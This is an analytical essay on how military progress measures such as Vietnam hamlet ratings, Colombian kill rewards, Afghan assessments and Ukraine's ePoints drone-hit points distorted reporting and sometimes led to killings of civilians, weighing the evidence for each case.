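Kalyvas and Kocher (2009), in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, used the hamlet records to study where each side killed civilians. They were testing a theory that selective killing depends on information. An armed group that wants to kill an informer and spare his neighbours needs someone to identify him, and people will do that only if the group can protect them from revenge. Selective killing should therefore be rare where the two sides are evenly matched. It should also be rare where one side has complete control, because few of its enemies remain, and most common where a group is dominant but its rival still has a foothold.

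The records largely fitted this theory. The Viet Cong killed selectively mainly where they had predominant but incomplete control. South Vietnamese and American forces killed indiscriminately, mostly in areas the Viet Cong dominated. Violence was less common in the most contested hamlets, so a lack of violence did not always mean that a hamlet was secure.

Random ratings of control would have been very unlikely to produce this pattern, because random errors blur a relationship and don't usually create one that rises and then falls. Shared errors are a bigger concern, because the same system supplied the reports of violence and the ratings of control. An adviser who believed the Viet Cong ran a hamlet might have blamed them for any unexplained death there. But that would make reported selective killings rise steadily with Viet Cong control, and they peaked before control was complete. The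 ratings therefore seem to have carried real information about who held a hamlet, which agrees with the Army's finding that the original security grades were more reliable than the development grades.

The ratings were still more useful to researchers than to someone choosing a target, because errors partly cancel out over thousands of hamlets, but a planner who trusts one wrong grade may bomb the wrong people.

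Dell and Querubin also considered the charge that advisers inflated their reports. David Donovan, a former adviser, wrote in a memoir that overworked officers collected the information hastily, left it to subordinates and faked progress. Dell and Querubin reply that the scores tended to get worse during the period they studied. Advisers therefore can't all have been reporting improvement, but some inflation could have hidden a steeper decline.

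The link between control and violence may not hold in the same form elsewhere. Kalyvas (2012) reviewed later local-level research in *Micro Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* and acknowledged that the findings were sometimes contradictory, which he considered natural for a new field.

### Rewards for combat kills in Colombia

Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in 2002 after a campaign dominated by the country's long war with left-wing guerrillas. He expanded the armed forces and pressed them for results. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) describes how the army rewarded combat kills with leave, medals, training courses and promotion. One soldier said that a killing earned his unit 15 days of leave, and that soldiers tried to earn leave before important holidays.

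In November 2005 a secret directive set cash rewards for killing or capturing members of armed groups and for seizing weapons. The money was officially for civilian informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some received it. The directive limited the number of rewards for top leaders but not for ordinary fighters. Units did not need a superior's approval before an operation, and after a killing they could produce the intelligence that justified it.

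Some soldiers and officers responded by murdering civilians and reporting them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these cases false positives. The soldiers abducted people or lured them to remote places, shot them and planted weapons on the bodies. The victims were often petty criminals, homeless people or people with mental illnesses. The staging was sometimes careless. One victim had his boots on the wrong feet, and forensic tests showed that the gun in another's hand had not been fired. The government changed the rewards after the press reported in 2008 that the army had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, near Bogotá.

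Estimates of the number of victims vary greatly. Acemoglu and colleagues used records from CINEP, a Jesuit research centre that relies on newspapers and reports from clergy and other local sources, which list 1,513 victims from 1988 to 2011. The UN human rights office put the number at up to 5,000. In 2021 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a tribunal created under Colombia's 2016 peace agreement, counted at least 6,402 victims from 2002 to 2008 alone. In September 2025 the tribunal sentenced 12 former soldiers to up to eight years of restorative work, instead of prison, for their part in 135 killings in the Caribbean region.

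The CINEP records therefore omit most of the victims. Comparisons between places would still be sound if the centre missed the same share of victims everywhere. But if witnesses were more afraid to speak where courts were weak, the study would understate the harm from weak courts.

### Colonels, generals and weak courts

Acemoglu and colleagues adapted Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to an officer who can fight guerrillas or murder civilians. In the simplest case, where effort on one doesn't affect the cost of the other, his effort on false kills is

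a = πsα/c

Here *s* is the reward for a credited kill, π is how much the officer cares about it, and α reflects how easily he can pass off a false kill as genuine. Each further unit of effort adds a burden of *c* times the effort he is already making, so he stops when that burden equals the reward he expects, πsα. If a weak court raises α from 0.1 to 0.5, his effort on false kills increases fivefold. His effort on real combat doesn't depend on α, as long as combat causes no accidental civilian deaths that he could claim as kills.

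This made it possible to distinguish murder from accidents. If the false positives were accidents of harder fighting, there should also have been more genuine guerrilla deaths where courts were weak, because officers could claim the accidental deaths as well and would have had more reason to fight. If they were murders, false positives could be more common where courts were weak without any increase in guerrilla deaths.

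The researchers compared 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. They measured the weakness of local courts by the share of complaints against public officials that concerned judicial staff, using data from before the rewards began. They measured commanders' ambition by their rank. The army had grown so fast that it ran short of generals, so colonels led many brigades. Colonels had more to gain from a high count than generals did, because promotion to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career.

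| Yearly average per municipality | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive incidents | 0.010 | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| Incidents with genuine combat kills | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.058 |
| Share of brigades led by colonels | 11% | 22% | 44% |

During the reward period, false positives increased more where colonels commanded more of the brigades and where courts were weaker. Genuine combat kills also increased more under colonels, but not where courts were weaker, a pattern that fits deliberate murder better than accidents.

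These differences account for only a small part of the thirteenfold rise in false-positive incidents. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that there would have been 6–7% fewer false positives if generals had led every brigade, and about 10% fewer if every municipality had scored as well as the best on their measure of the courts. Either change would have altered the number of genuine combat kills by about 2% at most. The timing and the soldiers' testimony strongly suggest that the rewards were responsible, but comparing municipalities cannot prove what caused a nationwide rise.

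Acemoglu and colleagues say that their estimates are not causal. The result for colonels is more fragile, since it shrinks and loses statistical significance when they don't control for other local characteristics. False positives almost disappeared after 2008, even though the share of brigades led by colonels had doubled, which helps them answer the objection that colonels were simply less experienced or worse at controlling their men. But the government ended the rewards at about the same time as it dismissed senior officers and set up a special unit of prosecutors, so fear of prison may have mattered as much as the loss of rewards.

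Colonel Borja, who led a special unit in the 11th Brigade, confessed to 57 false positives. He said his commander, Colonel Peña, set targets for kills, worried about how the brigade ranked against others and advised subordinates on how to claim rewards. Officers who missed their quota had to leave. When General Jorge Arturo Salgado took over, he investigated the reports and fired Borja, and the brigade's reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60. Not all generals were as scrupulous, and by 2015 prosecutors were investigating 16 active or retired generals.

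### What happened to security

The rewards did not visibly improve security in municipalities with more colonels, where they should have had the most influence. Compared with other municipalities, guerrilla and paramilitary attacks there fell no faster, and government attacks on armed groups became less common. Complaints against judicial staff also became a larger share of all complaints. This could mean that officers were undermining the courts that might investigate them, but the evidence is tentative because some versions of the analysis show an unexplained difference before the rewards began.

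Guerrilla attacks fell by about two-thirds nationally, from 0.96 a year per municipality before 2003 to 0.33 during the reward period. The rewards may not have caused the decline, because the armed forces nearly tripled in size over the decade and the guerrillas withdrew to more remote areas, either of which could explain it. Acemoglu and colleagues compare areas with each other, so they cannot show that Uribe's campaign as a whole failed.

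The Colombian evidence makes it more plausible that the body count led to killings of civilians in Vietnam, although it can't show how many. According to Dell and Querubin, the US Army's general counsel reported internally in 1970 that there was "a certain inescapable logic" to that accusation. They also cite Kinnard's survey, in which only 19% of the generals said the whole chain of command had carefully followed the rules of engagement before the My Lai massacre became public. Colombian soldiers had to plant a weapon on a dead farmer to make him look like a guerrilla, whereas American troops could count a dead man of fighting age as an enemy even if he was unarmed.

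## What official reviews found in Iraq and Afghanistan

The officers who ran the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan knew about the body count. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual called it misleading. It said enemy deaths could be a partly useful measure only if a commander could verify who the dead were and knew how many armed insurgents there had been to start with. James Bithorn, an army major, quotes the passage in *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan* (2014). He argued that the Army had failed to apply the lesson and that commanders in Afghanistan still paid far too much attention to what the enemy was doing.

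In 2009, eight years into the war in Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal took command of the NATO-led coalition and reported that it still had to develop effective ways to assess progress. It already had plenty of data. War on the Rocks' *Are We Winning Yet?* reports that someone offered an analyst a drive holding 47 terabytes of figures on the war that year. By September 2010, people at a NATO conference could list more than 20 separate assessments of the whole campaign. Much of what we know about the faults in these figures comes from reporters and from the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which Congress created in 2008 to audit American spending there.

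### A fall in attacks that never happened

In January 2013 the coalition reported that enemy-initiated attacks had fallen by 7% in 2012. It counted attacks with small arms, mortars, rockets and homemade bombs, but not bombs that troops found and cleared before they exploded. Leon Panetta, the defence secretary, had already said in December that violence was down. The report then disappeared from the coalition's website. When an Associated Press reporter asked why, officials admitted that attacks had not fallen, according to the agency's article *Taliban Attacks Not Down After All*.

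The coalition published trends rather than totals, but its charts suggested more than 28,000 attacks in 2011, so the error was roughly 2,000 attacks. A spokesman said the error occurred because staff had not properly entered data from operations that Afghan forces carried out on their own.

As the Afghans took over the fighting, this gap would have reduced the number of recorded attacks even if nothing else had changed. Suppose that insurgents attack 100 times a month, and that the coalition records every attack on its own troops but only half of the attacks on Afghans operating alone. If attacks on Afghans operating alone rise from 20 to 60 a month, recorded attacks fall from 90 to 70, a drop of 22%, because the coalition is recording a smaller share of the total.

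A week after the correction, the coalition stopped publishing the figures. Its spokesmen told RFE/RL that the database was becoming less accurate. They also said that a tally of attacks was "not the most complete measure of the campaign's progress", which had been equally true when officials were citing the decline.

Better record-keeping would have corrected the false number, but it would still not have been a good measure of progress. Bithorn, drawing on a 2013 study by the defence analyst Anthony Cordesman, argues that when American reinforcements arrived in Helmand province in 2010, insurgents stopped making attacks they expected to lose and turned to attacks that would have a political effect. Fewer attacks could therefore mean a weaker enemy or a more careful one, as Thompson had warned about Vietnam. Coalition officials replied that about 80% of attacks took place where less than 20%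 of the population lived. That was more informative than the total, but it did not show who controlled the areas with few attacks.

The choice of starting year also mattered. Long War Journal's *ISAF* (2013) treated the 7% figure as suspicious and found that violence was still worse than before the reinforcements came. Later in 2013 the Pentagon reported another drop in enemy-initiated attacks, of 6%. *Continuing Conflict Is Not Victory* compares this with a 4% rise in civilians killed by insurgents that year, and suggests that the Pentagon was counting only attacks on foreign troops.

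### Soldiers on paper

The coalition's plan for leaving depended on Afghan forces, and it set targets of 171,600 soldiers and 134,000 police by October 2011. Yet the Afghan government did not know how many police it had. SIGAR compared the interior ministry's records for 30 September 2010 and found totals ranging from 111,774 to 125,218, according to the American Security Project. Foreign donors were paying most police salaries.

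Paying per soldier gives a commander a reason to report men he does not have. If he has 70 soldiers and lists 100, he may be able to keep the 30 extra salaries. Iraqis and Afghans called such men ghost soldiers. In late 2014, after Islamic State had routed much of the Iraqi army, Prime Minister Haider al-Abadi announced that investigators had found 50,000 of them in four divisions. In early 2019, the coalition in Afghanistan put the size of the country's security forces at about 309,000. Later that year it began counting only people enrolled in a biometric pay system, and the published total fell by tens of thousands.

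The number in this case was false because people were rewarded for misreporting it. Unlike the body count, it didn't give anyone a reason to kill, but it left real soldiers in posts with too few men to hold them. Auditors found the false figures by comparing one list with another, and officials found them by checking names against fingerprints. Neither method required anyone to judge how the war was going.

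Even an accurate total could hide a serious weakness. One assessment described the Afghan police as "nearly 100 percent filled", although they had too many patrolmen and too few officers and sergeants. For example, a force with posts for 800 patrolmen and 200 leaders would be 99% full with 900 patrolmen and 90 leaders, even though more than half of its leadership posts would be empty. A headcount also does not show whether soldiers will fight. In July 2021, five weeks before the Taliban entered Kabul, President Joe Biden cited Afghanistan's 300,000 troops as a reason to think a Taliban victory was not inevitable.

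### Ratings that cost a unit its mentors

From 2005 the coalition rated Afghan army and police units from 1 (most capable) to 4. The mentors who advised a unit also graded it. SIGAR's *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (June 2010) was the first independent evaluation of this system. It notes that officials described top-rated units as capable of "independent operations", although the definitions generally required only that a unit could do its main job with limited coalition support.

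SIGAR also followed the ratings for 12 months, from February 2009 to January 2010, to see whether units kept them.

| | Army units | Police districts |
|---|---|---|
| Units followed | 137 | 101 |
| Fell by at least one level | 52 (38%) | 67 (66%) |
| Units that had held the top rating | 51 | 31 |
| Fell from the top rating | 20 (39%) | 22 (71%) |
| Regained it by January 2010 | 11 | 4 |
| Still below it in January 2010 | 9 (18%) | 18 (58%) |

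A top rating was therefore weak evidence that a police unit could manage alone. One team of mentors in the north told SIGAR that the police would "simply stop doing what we asked them to do" once the mentors left.

The rating system helped cause some of these falls. When an army unit reached the top level, the coalition moved most of its mentors to weaker units, and a police unit lost all its mentors. New recruits then arrived with nobody to train them. Mentors also brought protection, so an Afghan commander had good reason to stay at level 2. The system therefore rewarded Afghans for doing slightly badly, whereas American officers in Vietnam had an incentive to report high numbers. But the coalition's leaders wanted evidence of progress, and someone reading a rating in Washington could not know which pressure had affected it more.

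The ratings were also a weak guide to fighting ability because they relied on things such as equipment and training. Colonel Dennis Devery, an American officer involved in the work, said the ratings had not given a clear picture of how ready the forces were, according to a Financial Times report carried by Dawn.

In April 2010 the coalition introduced a new system for rating Afghan units. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2012 that the highest rating had since changed from "independent" to "independent with advisers", and that this partly explained why more units were reaching it. The new wording was arguably more honest, since even good units needed help, but it meant that ratings from before and after the change could not be compared. By 2014 the coalition had fewer people to rate units. *Watchdog Calls Grades for Afghan Forces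 Bogus* (2014) reports SIGAR's warning that the coalition would have to rely on Afghan forces to rate themselves. The Americans had similarly relied on the South Vietnamese to rate their own hamlets in 1972.

### The district figures

From 2015, SIGAR's quarterly reports included the coalition's estimates of how many of Afghanistan's roughly 400 districts the government controlled or influenced. These estimates came much closer to measuring an outcome than a count of attacks did. In November 2017 General John Nicholson, the coalition's commander, called the share of the population under government control the "most telling" measure of success, according to Long War Journal (2019). He wanted that share to reach 80% within about two years.

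Instead, the government's share of districts fell from 72% in November 2015 to 54% in October 2018, according to KUOW's *The U.S. Public Will No Longer Have a Key Data Point*. The coalition then stopped making the assessments. SIGAR disclosed the decision in its *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* of April 2019. The coalition had told SIGAR that the data were "of limited decision-making value" to its commander, by then General Austin Miller, and that it had no other way of reporting district control to the command.

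SIGAR's staff gave a fuller account in *Operation Oversight Ep 13 Transcript*. The coalition's aim was now a negotiated settlement, and its officials said that trends in territorial control no longer served that aim. This is hard to accept as a reason for not collecting the information, because a negotiator needs to know what the other side holds to judge what it will demand. If commanders wanted to keep the figures from the Taliban, they could have classified them.

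The coalition had a better argument in the quality of the data, because the assessments depended on regional commanders' opinions. In May 2017 the coalition told SIGAR that it had "methodologically improved" the assessments by relying more on those opinions, according to Marine Corps Times' *Classified or nonexistent*. This change of method makes it risky to compare earlier assessments with later ones. But commanders had little reason to exaggerate their own losses of territory, and other measures were also getting worse. Insurgent attacks between December 2018 and February 2019 were 19% higher than a year earlier, and Afghan forces' casualties were 31% higher, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal.

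Nobody has shown that the district figures were false or that they changed how anyone fought. The coalition argued that the figures had become irrelevant, but only after they had moved a long way from its target. If a commander can drop a measure whenever it disappoints him, the measures he still publishes will make the war seem to be going better than it is.

### Announcing the dead again

In the first years of both wars, American commanders generally avoided announcing how many enemies they had killed. General Tommy Franks, who led both invasions, said that his forces did not do body counts. Officials became less reluctant during the campaign against Islamic State. In January 2015 Stuart Jones, the American ambassador to Iraq, said that air strikes had killed more than 6,000 of the group's fighters. Chuck Hagel, then defence secretary and a Vietnam veteran, responded that there had been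 a body count every day in Vietnam and that the United States had lost that war.

The figures kept rising, and in August 2016 Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who commanded the campaign, estimated that it had killed 45,000 fighters. Two years earlier the CIA had estimated that Islamic State had between 20,000 and 31,500 fighters. Either the group had replaced its whole army, the CIA's estimate was much too low, or the count of the dead was too high. This is why the Army's manual required knowing how many fighters the enemy had to begin with.

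General Raymond Thomas, the head of US Special Operations Command, said in February 2017 that more than 60,000 fighters had been killed. He said that he was not interested in morbid body counts but that this one mattered. When people asked whether his forces needed looser rules on the use of force, he could use the count to show that they were already killing a great many fighters. A count can answer that question reasonably well because the question is about output.

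Islamic State also held cities and fought for them, so anyone could check claims of progress against a map. Progress against the Taliban was harder to map. In 2018 the American command in Kabul began to announce Taliban deaths regularly, and in the same period it stopped assessing who controlled each district. Its strategy was to press the Taliban into a settlement by military means, so enemy losses were more relevant than they would have been if the aim had been to win over villagers. But the deaths would show that the strategy was working only if they made the Taliban more willing to compromise, and the announcements contained no evidence of that.

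### How staffs filled in the charts

In the autumn 2011 issue of the Naval War College Review, two analysts explained how headquarters produced such unreliable assessments. Stephen Downes-Martin, a physicist and former British intelligence officer, had spent six weeks advising a Marine headquarters in Afghanistan in 2010. Jonathan Schroden had worked on assessments of both wars for five years.

Downes-Martin found staffs rating conditions from 1 to 5 and then averaging the ratings, much as the first hamlet system had done. He objected that such numbers show only an order. In the American pay scale a captain is grade 3, a major grade 4 and a brigadier general grade 7, but a captain and a major do not add up to a brigadier general. Researchers do average ratings when the steps between them are roughly equal, so his objection does not rule out every average. It is stronger when the average hides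 a split. If half the people in a district back the government and half back the insurgents, average support is neutral. One staff proposed to report such a district as neutral, although it might be close to civil war.

Staffs also reported trends that might not exist. The coalition's opinion polls had a margin of error of about 10 percentage points in a single district, so a rise in support for the government from 50% to 60% could easily be chance. Downes-Martin's rule of thumb was to ignore changes under about 20 points. This is stricter than necessary, because the margin on the difference between two independent polls is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, but a rise of 10 points is below both thresholds. One headquarters used a form with boxes for "improving", "static" and "declining" but none for "unknown" because, the officer in charge explained, the military does not like to admit that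 it doesn't know.

Some of the data were invented. A senior civilian planner told Downes-Martin that he made up the figures he did not have. When a colonel asked troops whether they did the same, one replied, "Is this a trick question, sir?" *Learning from the Struggle to Assess Counterinsurgency and Stabilization Operations in Afghanistan* (White 2017) likewise found that overwhelmed staff had made up results to "satisfy the beast". These people had too many forms to fill in and never heard what became of them, and they do not seem to have been seeking medals or promotion. Campbell's Chicago census suggests that people report figures honestly when little depends on them, but figures that nobody appears to use can also be false, because the people reporting them have no reason to get them right.

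Mushen and Schroden (2014) found in *Are We Winning?* that some senior commanders had chosen measures and shaped assessments to support the message of progress they wanted to give policymakers and the public.

### The dispute over remedies

Schroden thought better measures alone would not help. He described a cycle in which vague manuals left staff untrained, untrained staff produced poor assessments, and commanders lost interest and never pressed for better manuals. He wrote that the military should stop doing these assessments until someone broke the cycle. Stopping would have saved a great deal of wasted work, but commanders and Congress would still have wanted to know whether they were winning. When the district figures ended in 2018, nothing better replaced them.

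Bithorn wanted a system like the hamlet scores to be in place from the start of a war. It would track local security and basic services over several years, and show when popular support fell below the minimum the campaign needed. He admitted that the original scores had given only indirect evidence of what villagers thought. He also wrote that the coalition had no system for measuring its effect on the population, but the coalition was already grading districts on coloured maps by their support for the government. Those maps had many of the faults of the hamlet scores and much less detail, since they graded whole districts.

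Ben Connable of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had studied both wars and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, though he considered the hamlet system the best of its kind. In *Embracing the Fog of War*, Connable (2012) argued that counterinsurgency is too unpredictable for a headquarters to assess by adding up numbers. He proposed "contextual assessment", which builds up from what people know about each area. However, local reports are harder to compare, which was one reason for the hamlet scores, and their writers can be as optimistic as people who fill in charts. Schroden, who also favoured written assessments, replied to this sort of worry that he and Connable meant something like a research paper, with figures and sources to support its argument, rather than an opinion piece.

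Others wanted to begin with a theory of how the campaign was supposed to work. An essay in Small Wars Journal calls an explicit "theory of change" one of the foundations of assessment. Downes-Martin proposed that staff write down in plain English why each objective mattered and choose their measures from that account. At a meeting in March 2010, someone suggested measuring child mortality because "Afghan families care about their children". None of the officers present could give a sound answer about whether child mortality bore on their objectives. With a written theory, they could have defended or rejected the measure. Even a wrong theory, once written down, is easier to test than a list of measures with no reasoning behind it. Downes-Martin also wanted each headquarters to appoint people to argue against its own conclusions.

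The coalition did try some of this. By 2011 its assessment group had started writing its quarterly reviews as narratives, but they were classified, so outsiders could not judge whether they were any better. The most widely used new method came from the US Agency for International Development (USAID), and British and American forces took it up in Helmand in 2009. They asked villagers four questions:

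- whether the village's population had changed in the past year
- what its most important problems were
- who could solve them
- what should be done first

Interviewers were supposed to ask why after each answer. The aim was to find out what caused instability in a particular place, choose projects that dealt with it, and see whether conditions improved.

Thousands of people trained in the method and many found it useful, although some complained that the interviews influenced the answers. White, who traced its history, found that none of the new methods, including this one, was ever used as its designers intended. Officials disagreed about what the mission was, so they measured progress towards different ends. Military orders to use the method did not bind civilian agencies working in the same districts. Units that had learned it went home, and their replacements often dropped it. In 2012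 a USAID study found that it had not solved the problem, and by 2013 the agency was introducing another method.

White blames these institutions rather than the methods, but his evidence does not settle the question because nobody saw how the methods worked under the conditions they were designed for. The methods also needed an agreed strategy, a single chain of command and staff who stayed long enough to see results. The coalition had none of these.

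## What is known of Ukraine's points for verified drone hits

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence uses counts of verified drone hits to decide which units get more drones. Under a scheme called Army of Drones: Bonus, better known as ePoints, a unit earns points for each hit it can prove on video and spends them on equipment. The government began the scheme as a trial in August 2024, two and a half years into Russia's full-scale invasion. By April 2026 about 95% of Ukraine's drone units had joined, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026).

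### From a video to a new drone

Many of the videos come from small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera and crashes into the target. The picture cuts out on impact, so a second drone usually has to film the result from above. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that each claim needs at least two supporting videos.

The unit uploads its footage to DELTA, the army's software for combining drone feeds, satellite images and troops' reports into one picture of the battlefield. Specialists from Brave1, a government defence-technology agency, then check it. The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* describes analysts in Kyiv who go through thousands of strikes a day and sort them into "hit" and "destroyed", which earn different numbers of points. They find artillery the hardest to judge because Russian crews hide and dig in their guns well.

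The unit spends its points in an online shop, the Brave1 Market, which offered more than 1,600 products in 2025. The unit orders from the manufacturer and the ministry pays. By November 2026 the shop had delivered more than 774,000 items, according to *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026). These orders supplement the army's central supplies.

Ukrainian crews earn equipment for their unit rather than the leave and cash that Colombian soldiers earned for kills. This weakens the motive of private gain, but a crew short of drones still badly wants points. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot, describes the scheme as "like a lifeline for us" in Business Insider's *Ukraine ‘E-Points’ System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026). The ministry also publishes rankings, so units compete for prestige.

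Developers use the same footage to train AI. The team behind DELTA runs Avengers Labs, a training platform with about five million labelled images of tanks, artillery, infantry, air defences and drones, most of them from DELTA. Developers use these images to train models to recognise targets in new ones. Ukraine's own detection system, Avengers, analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month. Britain gained access to Avengers Labs in August 2026 and Denmark in November.

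The points could affect what these models learn, because crews have most reason to film the targets that earn the most points. A model trained on many images of infantry and few of a rarer target will tend to be better at finding infantry. DELTA also takes in footage unrelated to the points, so the effect may be small.

### The prices and what followed them

Officials have changed the prices often and now keep them secret. The figures in the table come from public statements and interviews.

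| Target | Reported points |
|---|---|
| Infantryman killed | 2 at first, then 6, then 12 |
| Tank destroyed | 40, cut to 8 by August 2025 |
| Tank damaged | 20 in July 2025 |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 in July 2025 |
| Drone operator killed | 25 in August 2025; twice the infantry price from April 2026 |
| Soldier captured | Ten times the price of a kill |
| Jet-powered attack drone shot down | Five times the price of an ordinary Shahed drone, from December 2026 |

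The early point values made vehicles much more attractive targets than people. According to *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025), some crews chased armoured vehicles while Russian infantry came dangerously close. Drone commanders argued about this at monthly meetings with the commander-in-chief, and after one meeting officials raised the points for infantry to 6.

The later changes in points could affect which target a crew chooses. In an invented example, a crew has one drone left and can attack either a tank, with a 20% chance of destroying it, or an infantryman, with a 50% chance of killing him. At 40 points for the tank and 2 for the soldier, attacking the tank earns 8 points on average and attacking the soldier earns 1. At 8 points for the tank and 12 for the soldier, the averages are 1.6 and 6, so the crew now earns more by attacking the soldier, even if the tank is about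 to fire on a Ukrainian trench.

Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the scheme as minister of digital transformation and is now defence minister, said that raising the reward for hitting infantry from 2 points to 6 doubled the number of enemies destroyed in one month. He also complained that units were killing so quickly that Ukraine could not deliver new drones in time, according to Euromaidan Press's summary of *Politico*'s reporting.

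It is unclear whether the next increase, from 6 to 12 points, had a similar effect. The Independent reports that units in the scheme killed or wounded 18,000 Russians in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024, and links the rise to the increase in points. But Laichter (2026), in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*, dates the increase to that same September, so it can explain little of a rise that took a year, though Shevko had already mentioned a value of up to 12 points in June. The comparison also starts when the scheme was only about two months old.

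The figures for the following months fit Fedorov's claim better. Verified casualties reached 34,544 in December 2025, and he said in April that the higher reward had "paid off". But officials had raised the reward because Russia was sending forward more small groups of infantry, which also gave crews more people to hit. Russian losses also tend to rise in autumn and winter, when soldiers have less foliage to hide under. And a higher reward gives crews more reason to film and submit kills they would have made anyway.

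The effect of cutting the points for tanks is even harder to determine. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, said that Russia had pulled its equipment back from the front because drones were destroying it so quickly. Crews would therefore have found fewer tanks regardless of the points offered. In November 2026 verified strikes on armoured fighting vehicles rose 2.6-fold, but that may only be because Russia was using more of them.

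Officials could learn more by comparing hits on each kind of target in the weeks just before and after a reward changes. The jet-drone bonus, which the ministry announced on 4 December 2026, would be a good case to study. It applies to short-range air defence units that shoot down Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones. The ministry could check whether these units bring down a larger share of those drones than before and whether they let more of the slower Shaheds through.

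### The aim of 50,000 losses a month

In January 2026 Fedorov told journalists that one of his strategic goals was to kill 50,000 Russians a month. Kravchenko and Kovalenko report in *Our goal is to kill 50 000 Russians per month* that he said 35,000 had died the month before, all verified on video, and that at 50,000 "we will see what will happen to the enemy". He also said that people who could not show measurable results could not stay in the system.

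President Volodymyr Zelensky explained the reasoning six days later in a speech to drone units, published as President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Must Maintain Leadership and Prevail in Every Cycle of Technological Development* (2026). He said Ukrainian forces should inflict more losses each month than Russia could replace, which is the same goal as Westmoreland's crossover point. He called 50,000 losses a month the "optimal level" for making Russia weigh what it was fighting for. Zelensky described December's 35,000 as killed and badly wounded, so Fedorov was wrong, or at least imprecise, to call them all "killed".

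Zelensky seems to have seen the danger of relying on this number. In the same speech he said that Russian losses could not be "the first and the last key objective" of Ukraine's work with drones. He also wanted units to disrupt supplies far behind the front, eliminate drone operators and intercept more Shaheds. But he set the ministry and the army the task of reaching 50,000, and officers under pressure may remember that figure better than the qualification.

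### Hits, verified casualties and the General Staff's total

Ukraine publishes three counts, which news reports sometimes confuse. A drone hit is a drone's strike on its target, which could be a soldier, a truck, an oil refinery or another drone, whether or not the target is destroyed. A verified casualty is a Russian soldier whom video shows killed or seriously wounded. The General Staff, which runs Ukraine's armed forces, publishes a broader total based on units' combat reports and intelligence.

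| 2026 | Drone hits | Verified casualties | General Staff's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 151,200 | 35,351 | |
| April | | 35,203 | |
| July | | | 42,860 |
| October | 257,264 | About 41,500 | 54,400 |
| November | | Over 51,000 | 68,104 |

The October figure for verified casualties is calculated from the ministry's statement, reported in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sets New Record With Over 51,000 Verified Strikes Against Russian Troops*, that November's figure was 23% higher. The Kyiv Independent describes the March total as targets "destroyed", but it seems to belong to the same series as the totals for hits.

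If it does, drone hits rose by 70% between March and October while verified casualties rose by only about 17%. Most of the extra hits must therefore have struck something other than soldiers, or failed to kill or seriously wound them. Someone who judged the campaign by hits alone would think its effect on the Russian army had grown much faster than the casualty count suggests.

About three-quarters of the General Staff's total had video support in both October and November, so November's record didn't come from a surge in unfilmed claims. The General Staff's total and the video count aren't independent, though, because the same units supply the reports for one and the videos for the other.

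Neither total shows how many of the casualties died, though the drone forces' daily figures sometimes do. They claimed a record 801 soldiers hit on 8 November, including 281 killed (35%), according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Unmanned Systems Forces Set New Record, Hitting 801 Russian Troops* (2026).

Western estimates are of the same order as Ukraine's counts. *Russian Blood and Treasure* (McCabe, 2026), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts Russian casualties at about 1.4 million since the invasion began. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026) gives CSIS's monthly range for 2026 as 30,000 to 34,000. Ukraine's verified counts for March and April were slightly above that range, even though they leave out the lightly wounded, so the counts may be somewhat inflated or the CSIS estimate may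 be low. CSIS isn't a complete outsider, because Fedorov named it as one of three institutes consulting for his ministry.

Britain said in November that Russia had suffered more than 54,000 casualties in October, a figure so close to Kyiv's that it may have come from there. But Britain also put the total for 2026 at more than 470,000. The General Staff's total was only 449,404 even at the end of November, according to h.ua's *Втрати російської армії у листопаді 2026 року встановили новий місячний рекорд* (2026). Britain must have used another source or definition for at least one of its figures.

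### Has Russia passed the crossover point?

CSIS estimated that Russia was recruiting about 27,000 people a month in the first half of 2026, fewer than its monthly casualties. That doesn't prove that its army was shrinking, because some of the wounded return. For example, if 10,000 soldiers were killed and 22,000 wounded in a month, and a quarter of the wounded returned to their units, the army would permanently lose 26,500 soldiers, slightly fewer than it recruited. This fits the judgement of Franz-Stefan Gady, an analyst quoted by the Washington Post in May, that Russian forces were neither expanding much nor "significantly shrinking".

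The autumn figures leave less room for doubt. *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) reports the economist Janis Kluge's estimate that Russia signed up about 29,000 people a month in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, the army would have kept its size in November only if 57% of the General Staff's 68,104 losses were errors or men who will return, or if Russia found soldiers elsewhere. The share is 43% if the 51,000 verified casualties are used instead. Both shares are high for a count that is supposed to cover only the dead and the badly wounded, so Russia probably lost more men than it recruited that month.

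Ukraine also met Fedorov's goal in November as measured by verified casualties, the measure he started from in January. The General Staff's total had passed 50,000 a month earlier.

### Casualties and ground

Russia took these losses for almost no change in the front line, and two estimates differ on which side gained ground in November. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, puts Russia's net gain at just under 20 square kilometres. *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (Костенко, 2026) reports that Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation that also maps the war, found that the area under Russian control shrank by 88 square kilometres.

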